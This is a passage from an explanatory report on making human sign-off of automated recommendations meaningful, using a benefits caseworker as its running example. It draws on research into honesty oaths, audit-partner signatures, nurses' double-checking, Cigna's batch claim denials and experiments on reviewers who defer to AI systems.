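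Her honesty matters when she signs that she has checked. If the statement reads "I compared the income figure with the pay slips" and she never opened them, she is in the same position as the person with the puzzles, because she knows the truth and benefits from a false answer. If a proper check takes eight minutes, skipping it on forty files a day saves her more than five hours, a stronger temptation than a few dollars in a laboratory.

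An oath could then help in two ways. It might make the caseworker unwilling to sign falsely, so that she goes back and opens the pay slips, or it might lead her to admit that she had not checked them, if the form lets her. Most forms don't, so a caseworker who has run out of time can only attest to a check she did not make or leave the family waiting. A "not checked" box would give the office accurate information about its workload, though few people will tick it if their supervisor treats it as an admission of fault.

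An oath would probably have less effect here than in a tax game. If the caseworker believes that the system is nearly always right, a false tick may seem harmless to her, or even kind, since the family gets its answer sooner. It would then resemble the mutually beneficial lies on which the oath given to future managers had less effect. She would also sign the same words thousands of times, whereas most participants in these experiments promised once. Even Shu and colleagues expected the effect of signing first to fade as people got used to it. Signing a whole batch of files with one click would presumably weaken it further.

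An oath also does nothing about sincere mistakes, such as those of the pilots who "remembered" warning signs that had never appeared.

### What the statement should name

The weakness of "I approve" is that it describes no facts. A caseworker who has read every document and one who has read none can both sign it truthfully. Statements that describe a check, or what the check found, expose the signer to contradiction:

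| Statement | What would make it false | What an auditor can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| "I approve" | Nothing | The login record, which shows only who approved and when |
| "I have reviewed this recommendation" | Never having looked at the recommendation | Very little, since a glance counts |
| "I compared the income figure with the pay slips" | Not having made the comparison | The log of which documents she opened |
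| "The pay slips are dated 3 May and 17 May and total $1,240" | A wrong date or amount | The pay slips |

In the last statement, the caseworker gives evidence instead of a promise. She can't easily complete it without opening the file, and if the system has counted one pay slip twice, she will notice when she is about to type the same date again. The auditor can check the statement against the pay slips instead of relying on the caseworker's conscience or memory.

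A log of the time spent on a review offers some of the same protection for the signed statement. In *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?*, researchers asked online workers to flip a coin and report the number of heads, and used the time each spent flipping to identify those who had shirked the task. An office can likewise flag a comparison logged at two seconds. But a document can stay open on a screen while the reviewer does something else, so a correct figure is stronger evidence than a long logged time.

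A caseworker can fill in a statement of evidence by copying the $1,240 total if the recommendation displays it, so the form should require something the recommendation does not show, such as the dates. Like a warning about known faults, the form may also draw her attention away from other problems, such as the letter about the new baby. The office could add a line for anything relevant that the system left out, but a reviewer in a hurry can write "none" every time. Each field takes time, so a form with twenty will probably get careless answers.

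The placement of the fields may matter, even though the placement of the signature does not. Accountable people tend to defend a view they have already committed to, so the caseworker should enter the dates and amounts before the "approve" button becomes available.

No study has directly tested any of this wording. The experiments on honesty oaths did not involve automated recommendations, and the experiments that did told people to verify the recommendations but did not ask them to attest that they had. Neither Skitka's order to verify nor Kupfer and colleagues' reminder of a legal duty had a significant effect. Those results suggest that adding "I have verified this recommendation" would do little, but they don't show whether it would help to use a form that people can complete only by looking something up.

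A statement that asks for evidence logically gives an auditor more to check. It may also make caseworkers catch more errors, but that is a plausible guess, and researchers who specialised in honesty guessed badly about which oaths would work. An office could test this by giving half of its caseworkers the old statement and half the new one, and counting how many seeded errors each half catches.

More precise wording also increases the risk to the person who signs. Nobody can prove that a caseworker did not "review" a recommendation, but anyone with the log can prove that she never opened the pay slips. Lawyers face a similar risk in courts that require them to sign certificates about their use of AI. The caseworker has little to complain about if the office gives her enough time to make the comparison, but without that time, the new wording requires her to sign forty false statements a day.

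## Deciding who signs: named individuals and second reviewers

A precise statement exposes its signer to blame, so the office must also decide who signs. It could name only the caseworker, have a manager certify the whole team's work, or have a colleague sign alongside the caseworker. The most useful evidence comes from company auditing and hospital nursing. Audit regulators introduced rules about names and signatures on known dates, so researchers can compare audits before and after, and hospitals have required second checks of medicines for decades.

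### Naming the auditor

An audit firm examines a company's accounts and publishes an opinion on them. The engagement partner, a senior member of the firm, leads the audit team. In the United Kingdom, the partner has had to sign the opinion by name for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. In the United States, firms have had to disclose the partner's name since 31 January 2017.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, expected that naming audit partners would change their behavior by putting their own reputations at risk. Its inspections had found that audit quality varied between partners in the same firm, which readers couldn't tell from the firm's name on the report. Accounting firms replied that partners already felt accountable to their employers and the regulator, and that naming them would raise costs by making them fear lawsuits.

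A simple before-and-after comparison cannot settle this, because other things change at the same time. Suppose that one benefits office begins naming its reviewers and its error rate falls from 8% to 6% over the next year. A second office names nobody, and its rate falls from 8% to 7%, perhaps because both offices received better software. The estimated effect of naming is the difference between the two changes:

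(6 − 8) − (7 − 8) = −1 percentage point.

This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two offices would have followed the same path without the new rule.

Nobody can observe the quality of an audit directly, so researchers look for signs of manipulated profits in the accounts that auditors approved. One common sign is discretionary accruals. These are the part of reported profit that rests on accounting estimates, such as how many customers will never pay, and that a statistical model cannot explain from the company's circumstances. Large discretionary accruals suggest that managers manipulated the estimates and the auditor allowed it.

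Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared UK companies before and after the signature rule, using American and other European companies as controls. Audit quality improved and audit fees rose. Discretionary accruals, a sign of earnings manipulation, fell by 0.041 relative to the control group. Companies also became less likely to just reach an earnings target, which is another sign of manipulation.

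By contrast, Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) found no substantial change on several measures after the Netherlands, which had no tradition of partner signatures, began requiring them. In *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, they compared Dutch audits under the requirement with earlier ones and with audits in the UK, which did not adopt signatures at the same time. Their calculations suggest that they would have detected an effect large enough to matter economically.

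### The American test

Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found higher audit quality, higher fees and shorter delays in the first year of the US rule, but they compared audits only with those of the year before. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, added two control groups. One was large companies that had already made the partner's name public. The researchers found these by searching corporate websites for recordings and transcripts of shareholder meetings at which someone identified the partner. The other was companies whose audit reports came out in the seven months before the rule took effect.

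When Cunningham and colleagues compared companies only with themselves a year earlier, they also found lower discretionary accruals and a lower predicted risk of misstated accounts. These improvements disappeared in comparisons with the control groups. Eight of their nine measures of audit quality showed no significant effect, but on the ninth, companies became quicker to recognise bad news in their accounts, relative to good news. Fees rose by about 4% compared with companies that had already named the partner, but not compared with the second group or a third group of UK companies.

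The study also limits how large an effect it could have missed. For discretionary accruals, the 95% confidence interval in the first comparison runs from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. The UK estimate, a fall of 0.041, is well outside that range, so naming partners in the United States probably had a much smaller effect than Carcello and Li found for signatures in the UK.

Part of the reason may be that the American rule requires less. US partners still sign the firm's name on the opinion. Their own names appear on a separate form, which the firm can file with the regulator up to 35 days later. The regulator had proposed a personal signature, but accounting firms objected, and one of the regulator's board members called the form a compromise. American partners also had more to fear than British ones before the rule, because they could face class-action lawsuits, which the UK prohibits.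 Like the pilots whom an accountability instruction did not affect, they may already have felt about as accountable as a rule could make them.

Neither explanation fits the Netherlands. Dutch partners did have to sign the opinion, and Blay and colleagues describe the Dutch legal and accounting environment as similar to the British one. If personal signatures improve audits where the risk of lawsuits is low, they should have improved Dutch audits too.

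The UK estimate may therefore be the one that needs explaining. *The facade of accountability* (2025) compared UK companies with those in four European markets that had introduced signatures earlier, and found that discretionary accruals rose in the UK after the rule, the opposite of Carcello and Li's result. The first British signatures came during the recession after the 2008 financial crisis, which hit countries and industries differently, so the choice of foreign control group could easily affect the result. *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information* (Liu, 2017) found that analysts had better information about UK companies after the rule than about French, German and Dutch ones. That supports Carcello and Li, but the recession could have distorted this comparison too.

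All of these studies measure companies' accounts rather than how carefully partners checked them. If a company had nothing to hide, a partner who spent longer on the evidence would not change its discretionary accruals. Misstated accounts would be a better measure, but in Cunningham and colleagues' data, companies announced corrections on average more than two years after the misstated period began, which is too late for a study of the rule's first year.

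The American result is probably the closest guide for the caseworker's office. Her supervisor can already identify her from the login record, so printing her name on the letter lets the family know who she is but adds little accountability. Naming should matter more in an office where staff approve decisions under a shared account or team name and nobody can tell who looked at a file.

### What naming one person does to everyone else

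Naming individuals can also change their behaviour in unwanted ways. A 2015 theoretical model cited by Cunningham and colleagues predicts that named audit partners will gather more evidence and report more cautiously than is worthwhile. By contrast, *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality* cites a 2017 study by Cianci and colleagues in which auditors made more aggressive judgements about write-downs (reductions in the stated value of a company's assets) after being named or signing.

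Naming the person responsible may also change how colleagues behave. Basu and Shekhar (2022), in a theoretical paper also called *What's in a Name?*, argue that disclosing audit partners' names gives them a stronger reason to protect their own reputations but a weaker reason to monitor one another, so audit quality may fall. When only the firm's name is public, a bad audit harms every partner, but naming the partner who led it shifts more of the harm to that person. In a benefits office, a colleague who notices something odd in one of the caseworker's files might likewise leave it alone because the caseworker's name is on it.

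### Certification by managers

When the American regulator first proposed partner signatures in 2009, it compared them to the certifications that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires from chief executives and finance chiefs. It argued that "the act of signing itself" has psychological effects. But the comparison assumes that executive certification worked, which is hard to show. The same Act created the regulator and required new audits of companies' internal controls, so better accounts after 2002 could be due to any of these changes.

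The content of the certification is still a useful model. A chief executive cannot check every invoice, so the Act requires her to certify that she has reviewed the report, that to her knowledge it contains no untrue statement, and that she has evaluated the controls meant to catch errors. A benefits manager could similarly certify that every caseworker can open the pay slips and has enough time to read them.

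Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, financial firms record in advance which senior manager is responsible for each part of the business. When a firm breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager responsible for that area if she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. A similar rule would be attractive for a benefits office because it would apply to the person who sets the workload. Although a caseworker can decide how carefully to read a file, only her manager can reduce the number of files from forty a day to twenty.

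### Two signatures on a dose of medicine

Adding a second signer can lead to diffusion of responsibility, in which each person does less because someone else shares the duty. The first reviewer may check less carefully because a colleague will look at the file later, and that colleague may do the same because someone competent has already approved it. In Skitka's flight simulator study, adding a second crew member did not significantly reduce errors.

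Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it to a patient. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the drug and dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that could influence the second, for example by saying "This is 5 millilitres of paracetamol, all right?"

Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, had observers follow 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Another reviewer, who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose, then compared what the observers had recorded with the patients' records to find errors. For 3,563 doses, hospital policy required a double-check:

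| Type of check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| None or incomplete | 231 | 6.5% |

Nurses followed the double-checking policy for more than 90% of doses, so an audit of signatures would have found almost nothing wrong. The odds of an error were 11% lower for double-checked doses than for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant (the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher). The comparison group had only 231 doses, so a useful benefit cannot be ruled out. Only 36 checks were independent, too few to show whether independent checks work.

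For another 1,577 doses, a double-check was optional, and nurses chose to do one for about a quarter of them. The odds of an error for these doses were 29% lower with a double-check, a statistically significant difference. Nurses who ask for a second opinion may get a more careful check because they want a real answer. But they may also be more careful in general or have more time, in which case their doses would contain fewer errors even without the check.

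The wider research is no more conclusive. Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* and rated three as good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 studies examined harm to patients, and only three reported whether and how they distinguished independent from primed checks.

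Double-checking can reduce errors but take a lot of time. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older study that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with one nurse and 2.12 with two. Double-checks in the children's hospital took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. If both figures applied to the same hospital, preventing one error would take about 124 hours of double-checking. That may be worthwhile for chemotherapy, where one error can kill, but it's hard to justify for paracetamol.

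### Why second checks become a formality

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's wards, found that nurses had come to use primed checks to meet a requirement for two signatures. The researchers judged these checks "performative at best". Some nurses thought a second check was unnecessary for many medicines because they already knew the drug and the patient. One said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Nurses also had too few colleagues and too little time for independent checks.

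She was usually right, which is why such habits last. A caseworker who renews the same family's benefits every six months could reason the same way and miss a letter about a new baby.

*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies and finds similar obstacles, including interruptions, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a second nurse. It also notes that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. Reminders, training with feedback, and barcode systems that record each check increased compliance in some hospitals, though few studies had tested them. Compliance is also a weak goal, since it was already high at the children's hospital. Zhao and colleagues recommend that policies define what an independent check is and reserve it for higher-risk situations.

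Independence is harder to achieve when software makes the recommendation. Two caseworkers who never speak to each other are still primed if both read "reject: income above limit" before opening the file. The second check is also independent of the system only if the second caseworker works out the family's income from the pay slips before seeing the system's figure.

### How much a second reviewer can add

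If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors and work independently, an error gets through only when both miss it. The chance of that is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so together they catch 84%. If the second reviewer checks properly only half the time, that reviewer's rate falls to 30% and the pair's falls to 72% (1 − 0.4 × 0.7).

That is still better than 60%, provided the first reviewer doesn't relax. If she also looks properly only half the time, the pair catches 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%, less than one attentive reviewer alone. With a half-attentive colleague behind her, she needs to catch about 43% of errors herself for the pair to match the 60% she would catch working alone. If she catches fewer than that, adding the second reviewer lets more errors through.

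Reviewers also tend to miss the same errors. Suppose that half of the system's errors are easy, such as a rejection that contradicts its own stated reason, and each reviewer catches 90% of them. The other half are hard, such as an overlooked letter, and each reviewer catches 30%. Each reviewer then catches 60% of all errors. Two reviewers together catch 99% of the easy errors and 51% of the hard ones, or 75% overall, instead of the 84% they would catch if their misses were independent. Most of the remaining errors are hard, and a third reviewer of the same kind would also miss most of those.

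More reviewers also means more chances to overturn a correct recommendation. Take the earlier example of a system that is right in 95% of cases and a reviewer who catches 60% of its errors but overturns 4% of its correct recommendations. The effect of adding an equally good, independent colleague depends on what happens when they disagree:

| Who can overturn the system | Errors corrected | Correct recommendations overturned | Final accuracy |
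|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60% | 4% | 94.2% |
| Either of two reviewers | 84% | 7.8% | 91.8% |
| Two reviewers, only if both agree | 36% | 0.2% | 96.6% |

Giving each reviewer a veto corrects the most errors but produces the least accurate decisions. Requiring agreement corrects far fewer errors but prevents almost all mistaken overrides, so it is the only one of the three rules that is more accurate than the system alone. This ranking depends on the invented numbers and treats all errors as equally serious. If a wrong rejection harms a family far more than a wrong approval costs the state, an office could let either reviewer overturn a rejection but require both to overturn an approval. It could also have reviewers look again when they disagree. Nurses can do this easily because recalculating a dose takes only a few minutes.

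### Code written with AI

Software projects face the same choice as programmers submit more code written with AI. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, a guide for contributors to the core of the Linux operating system, keeps one human owner for every change. That person must review all AI-generated code, take full responsibility for it and add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that they have the right to submit the code. AI agents must not add this line. Contributors should also disclose AI help with an "Assisted-by" line. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the guide grew out of a 2025 meeting of the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. The developer who promised to write the guide did not commit to enforcing it.

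A signature cannot prove that the contributor read the code, but the guide also requires an AI assistant to try to create a reproducer, a way of triggering the fault on demand, before it reports a non-trivial bug. The assistant must also state what it could not build or test. According to the guide, maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes. A reproducer makes their review more independent because they can trigger the fault themselves instead of relying on the contributor's description.

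In March 2026, after several outages, an Amazon senior vice-president wrote to staff that AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers would need sign-off from more senior engineers, according to a Financial Times report described in *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026). Amazon denied requiring this and told Fortune (2026) that it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It also said that only one of the incidents involved AI and none involved AI-written code. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a wider 90-day "reset" in which all changes to 335 critical systems needed two reviews, whether or not they were written with AI.

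Whatever Amazon's actual policy is, senior approval has one advantage over the hospital checks, because a senior engineer is unlikely to be afraid to question a junior one. But AI tools let junior engineers produce more code, which leaves senior engineers less time to review each change. Junior engineers may also check their own work less carefully if they expect a senior colleague to find the faults. The reports contain no figures on how many faults such reviews catch.

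### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a second reviewer for some uses of AI. An organisation that uses AI to identify people remotely, for example by matching faces on camera footage to a database, may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law, which could exempt many of the cases in which a false match does the most damage.

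"Separately" rules out a single check with two signatures, but it allows both people to see the machine's answer. If both look at the same two photographs under the words "match: 97%", they are likely to make the same mistake. An organisation could make the second check more independent by showing the second person several similar faces, without scores, and asking which, if any, is the person on the footage.

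### One owner, two checkers or divided tasks

In the caseworker's office, most files should have one named owner. A routine second signature would take as much time as it did in the hospital, and without a rule to keep the second review independent, the first reviewer's decision would probably prime the second reviewer. With one owner, an auditor also knows whom to ask, and the caseworker cannot assume that someone else will open the pay slips.

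A second reviewer makes sense for decisions that are seriously harmful if wrong and hard to reverse, such as ending a family's benefits. The second caseworker should get the documents without the recommendation or her colleague's conclusion, and record her own answer before seeing either. If the office cannot do this for every such case, reviewing a random sample this way would be better than collecting two signatures on all of them.

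When there are different kinds of errors to catch, the office can divide the work instead. One caseworker could compare the income figure with the pay slips, while another reads the remaining documents for anything the system left out, such as the letter about the baby. Each signs for a different task, so neither can leave the work to the other. The second caseworker also looks for omissions without a recommendation to direct her attention, which should help with the errors that training and prompts did not reduce in the flight simulator. No experiment has compared this arrangement with two full checks, and neither caseworker is responsible for an error that falls outside both tasks. One of them should therefore also sign for the final amount.

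## Giving the signer the means to check

A signature adds nothing to the decision if the signer had no way of finding a mistake, whether one caseworker signs or two. A signer needs all four of these: time to look, information to compare with the system's answer, the skill to interpret it, and the authority to change the result.

### Doctors who signed 50 denials at a time

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, rejected claims. Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's system, PXDX, compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If the two didn't match, the system marked the claim for denial and passed it to a Cigna doctor to sign.

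According to internal documents, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Former employees said that the doctors signed in batches and never saw the patients' records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one of them said. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the two months. Even if she had spent eight hours a day on them for 40 days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each.

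One of the rejected claims was for a $350 blood test that had found a vitamin D deficiency. When the patient appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial, so appeals could not replace the missing check.

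These doctors had the training to judge a claim but lacked the time and the records. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that reviewing every rejection by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. Much of the saving therefore came from skipping the review. A benefits office has the same problem if it buys software to reduce its staff and budgets almost no time for reviewing the output.

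Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment for routine tests, and that nobody is denied care, since the review happens after treatment. In a later statement quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), the company said the process "is not powered by AI or an algorithm".

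Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Under their insurance plans, a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its process satisfied that term. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd rejected Cigna's reading, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He let a claim for breach of fiduciary duty continue. But he dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits, with permission to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). He also found that three of the plaintiffs' claims had never gone through PXDX.

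At that stage, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish how Cigna's doctors worked. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) again denied that PXDX is an "algorithm", but it admitted using the process to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. By August 2026 the company had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027.

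### The caseworker's day

An office can reach the same position without intending to. Suppose that the caseworker's office gives her 120 cases a day, and that a proper review takes six minutes:

120 × 6 minutes = 720 minutes = 12 hours.

The signer can review 80 cases in an eight-hour day without a break. If she signs 120 statements that she has reviewed a case, at least 40 are false, and her manager could have calculated this in advance. Better wording or a stricter auditor cannot help, because she would need four more hours to review every case. If a warning about the system's errors led her to read each file more carefully, she would need even more time.

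She will rarely have the full eight hours, either. If phone calls, meetings and breaks take 90 minutes, she has time for 65 reviews, and the office needs nearly two caseworkers for its 120 cases.

With only one, she can spend about three minutes on every file, or review 65 properly and sign the other 55 unread. The second approach can work reasonably well if the office chooses the 65 carefully and sends out the other 55 marked as unreviewed, without her signature. Suppose that six of the 120 recommendations are wrong and a full review catches 60% of errors. If she reviews 65 files at random, she will catch about two errors. If the office can rank the files by risk, so that five of the six errors are among the first 65, she will catch three. She should also review a few of the other 55 at random, since the ranking will miss kinds of error nobody expected.

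The office should find the six-minute figure by timing careful reviews. If it uses the times in its existing logs, it will be measuring how long people take when they are already rushing.

### Reviewing an AI system that gets worse

Reviewers with plenty of time can still fail to notice that a system has stopped working. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The study calls them all physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Participants could replay each recording as often as they liked.

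The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, but its recommendations were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also showed a visual display from a different recording, as a further sign that something had broken.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong at the end, so participants must have followed it 42% of the time. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a 5-point scale.

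Tiredness does not seem to explain the decline. Half of the participants answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, and the accuracy of these first answers did not fall significantly during the session. Once the AI began to deteriorate, their first answers were more accurate than their final ones. Their confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure may have led them to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

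Participants had no other test results for the patients, so when they disagreed with the AI, they had little to help them decide which judgment was wrong. Their only information about its reliability was out of date. A caseworker is in a similar position if the only accuracy figure she knows dates from when her office bought the system.

On the first ten recordings, participants also did worse than if they had always followed the AI, scoring 81% instead of 90%. They must have overturned between 10% and 21% of its correct answers, depending on how often they caught its one error.

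Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed than doctors to detect a malfunction, because they can monitor results across many patients. A caseworker who sees one file at a time may not notice that the system's rejections have doubled since Monday, but her office can count them and suspend the system. The decline in the experiment was unusually steep, and a real malfunction could be harder to notice.

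Experience helps somewhat. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the 50 suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
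| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. More experienced radiologists did better only when the suggestions were wrong, and even then the most experienced got more than half of the ratings wrong. An office therefore cannot identify its best reviewers from their everyday accuracy if most of the system's recommendations are correct. Schlicker and colleagues found that experience made no difference, but only 11 of their participants were experienced doctors, and few participants were heart specialists.

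### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Many researchers have proposed that reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's, so that they have to examine the evidence themselves. The heart-sound experiment showed no sign of a benefit from this. On the last ten recordings, participants who decided first got 52% correct in the end, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer from the start. The gap is less than twice its standard error, so deciding first may not have done harm.

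*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) seems at first to report the opposite. In its first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three criminal cases and judged whether the probability of guilt was high, medium or low. Within each case, the statements all supported the same judgment. A simulated AI system also assessed each case, but its assessment of the third contradicted the statements.

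One group judged each case and then saw the AI's assessment, which they could confirm or change. The other group confirmed or changed the AI's assessment first and then gave their own judgement. A second experiment with 260 people used nine cases, three of them with wrong assessments. When the AI was wrong, the results were:

| Correct answers | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, own judgement | 66.2% | 36.8% |
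| First experiment, when confirming or changing the AI's assessment | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Second experiment, when confirming or changing it (right in all three cases) | 31.3% | 29.5% |

The large difference in the first row is between people who had not yet seen the wrong assessment and people who had. Once the first group saw it too, their accuracy fell from 66% to 43%, and they no longer did significantly better than the others. Deciding beforehand therefore had no clear benefit in either study when people had to respond to the AI's answer.

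The two studies differ in how people gave way. Of the 74 people in the first experiment who judged first, only 10 ended up with the AI's answer and 32 gave the right one, so the other 32 must have chosen "medium". The wrong assessment made people unsure more often than it convinced them. The participants listening to heart sounds had no middle option, so they had to guess if they were unsure. A benefits form that offers only "approve" and "reject" has the same limitation. Adding a "refer" button would let an unsure caseworker get the file a second look.

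Agudo and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments in which judging first improved people's answers. In one, by Green and Chen, participants predicted whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. In the other, by Buçinca and colleagues, participants identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Judging first may therefore help with some tasks, but an office can't assume it will help with its own.

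Reviewers' first answers are valuable even if they later abandon them. In Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, at least 17 people gave up a correct judgement after seeing the AI's. An office can avoid this loss by recording the reviewer's first answer and sending any disagreement with the AI to someone else. Agudo and colleagues recommend a similar process, in which the AI gives a second opinion on a human decision and a third party settles disagreements.

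Suppose that a caseworker working alone is right in 90% of cases and the system in 95%, and that their errors are independent. In 1,000 decisions to approve or reject, they disagree 140 times and make the same mistake 5 times. If a third person settles 90% of the disagreements correctly, 14 of those decisions will be wrong, for a total of 19 errors, compared with 50 for the system alone. The real gain would be smaller, because people and software often get the same cases wrong.

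This procedure also takes more time. With 120 cases a day, about 17 would go to the third person, and the caseworker would have to decide every case from scratch. An office might therefore reserve it, like second reviews, for decisions to reject or end benefits. For other decisions, a form that asks for dates and amounts from the pay slips could serve a similar purpose, if the software compares her entries with its own figures and stops the case when they differ. Otherwise she may assume that she misread something.

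### Letting people adjust the answer

Reviewers who are allowed to change recommendations but have no additional information can make decisions less accurate. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) had 292 people in Switzerland predict American school students' rank, from 0 to 100, in a national mathematics test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background, and earned more for accurate predictions. They chose to receive estimates from either a statistical model or another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. Some had to submit the estimate unchanged, while others could adjust it.

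People who could not adjust the model's estimate chose the model 66% of the time. Those who could adjust it chose the model 7 percentage points more often and were more confident in their predictions. But their predictions were slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 points instead of 17.4.

Participants changed the estimate in 63% of cases, so they weren't just approving whatever they saw. But they adjusted only 60% of the least accurate quarter of estimates, which were off by at least 26 points, compared with 64% of the more accurate ones. They also made smaller changes to the least accurate estimates.

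This is less surprising given that they had only the nine facts the model had already used. Its largest errors would have been for students whose results were unusual for their background, and nothing in the profile could identify those students. A caseworker is similarly limited if her screen shows only the figures the system used. To find its mistakes, she needs the original pay slips or the family's phone number.

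Caseworkers may still accept a new system more readily if they can change its recommendations, but their acceptance isn't evidence that its decisions have improved.

### Authority to disagree

A reviewer may have the formal power to override a system but find that overriding it takes more effort than agreeing. Prison officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to estimate whether inmates will reoffend, and an official who changes an estimate needs a second person to validate the change. Agudo and colleagues cite a finding that the officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time. By contrast, more than 80% of the participants in Agudo and colleagues' first experiment changed the AI's wrong assessment, though often only to "medium".

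That rule may explain part of the difference, but the officials may also agree with the estimates because they usually seem reasonable. Only 18% of the inmates whom the system rated high-risk reoffended. This figure does not show how many estimates the officials should have changed, because a high-risk rating can still be useful if other inmates reoffend much less often.

Evidence about what happens to employees who often override an AI system is hard to find. The closest example also comes from Cigna. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports the account of Debby Day, a doctor who reviewed patients' cases there for nearly 15 years. She said she kept finding mistakes in files the company's nurses had prepared, such as the wrong name, body part or disease. In one case, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, who needed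 an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the file, avoiding an almost certain denial.

Cigna tracked the minutes its doctors spent on each decision. Day said that her managers didn't want to hear about the mistakes, put her on a performance improvement plan and, in 2020, warned that she might lose her job if she did not work faster. This is one former employee's account, and nurses, not software, prepared the files. But it shows how managers who enforce a speed target can end up penalising a reviewer for correcting errors, even if no rule forbids it.

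The caseworker could face the same pressure. If each override takes 15 minutes of paperwork, ten overrides take as long as 25 reviews. A supervisor who counts closed cases will then think she is slow on the days when she catches the most errors. The office can avoid this by counting time spent on overrides as completed work and judging overrides by whether they were correct. It should also hold the decision while an override awaits approval, or a family could lose its benefits before anyone reads her objection.

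### Conditions for requiring a signature

An office can check the following conditions before it asks anyone to sign:

| Condition | How to check it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer has enough time | Multiply the day's cases by the minutes a careful review takes | Cigna's doctors reportedly spent 1.2 seconds per denial |
| She can see evidence that the system did not use or may have misread | Ask her to trace a figure to its original document | Sele and Chugunova's participants had only the model's own information and made its estimates worse |
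| Someone else monitors the system and tells her when it changes | Compare its recent results with earlier ones | Only 6 of 48 participants in the heart-sound experiment mentioned the decline unprompted |
| She can recognise wrong recommendations | Test her with seeded errors | Radiologists' experience made a difference only when the suggestion was wrong |
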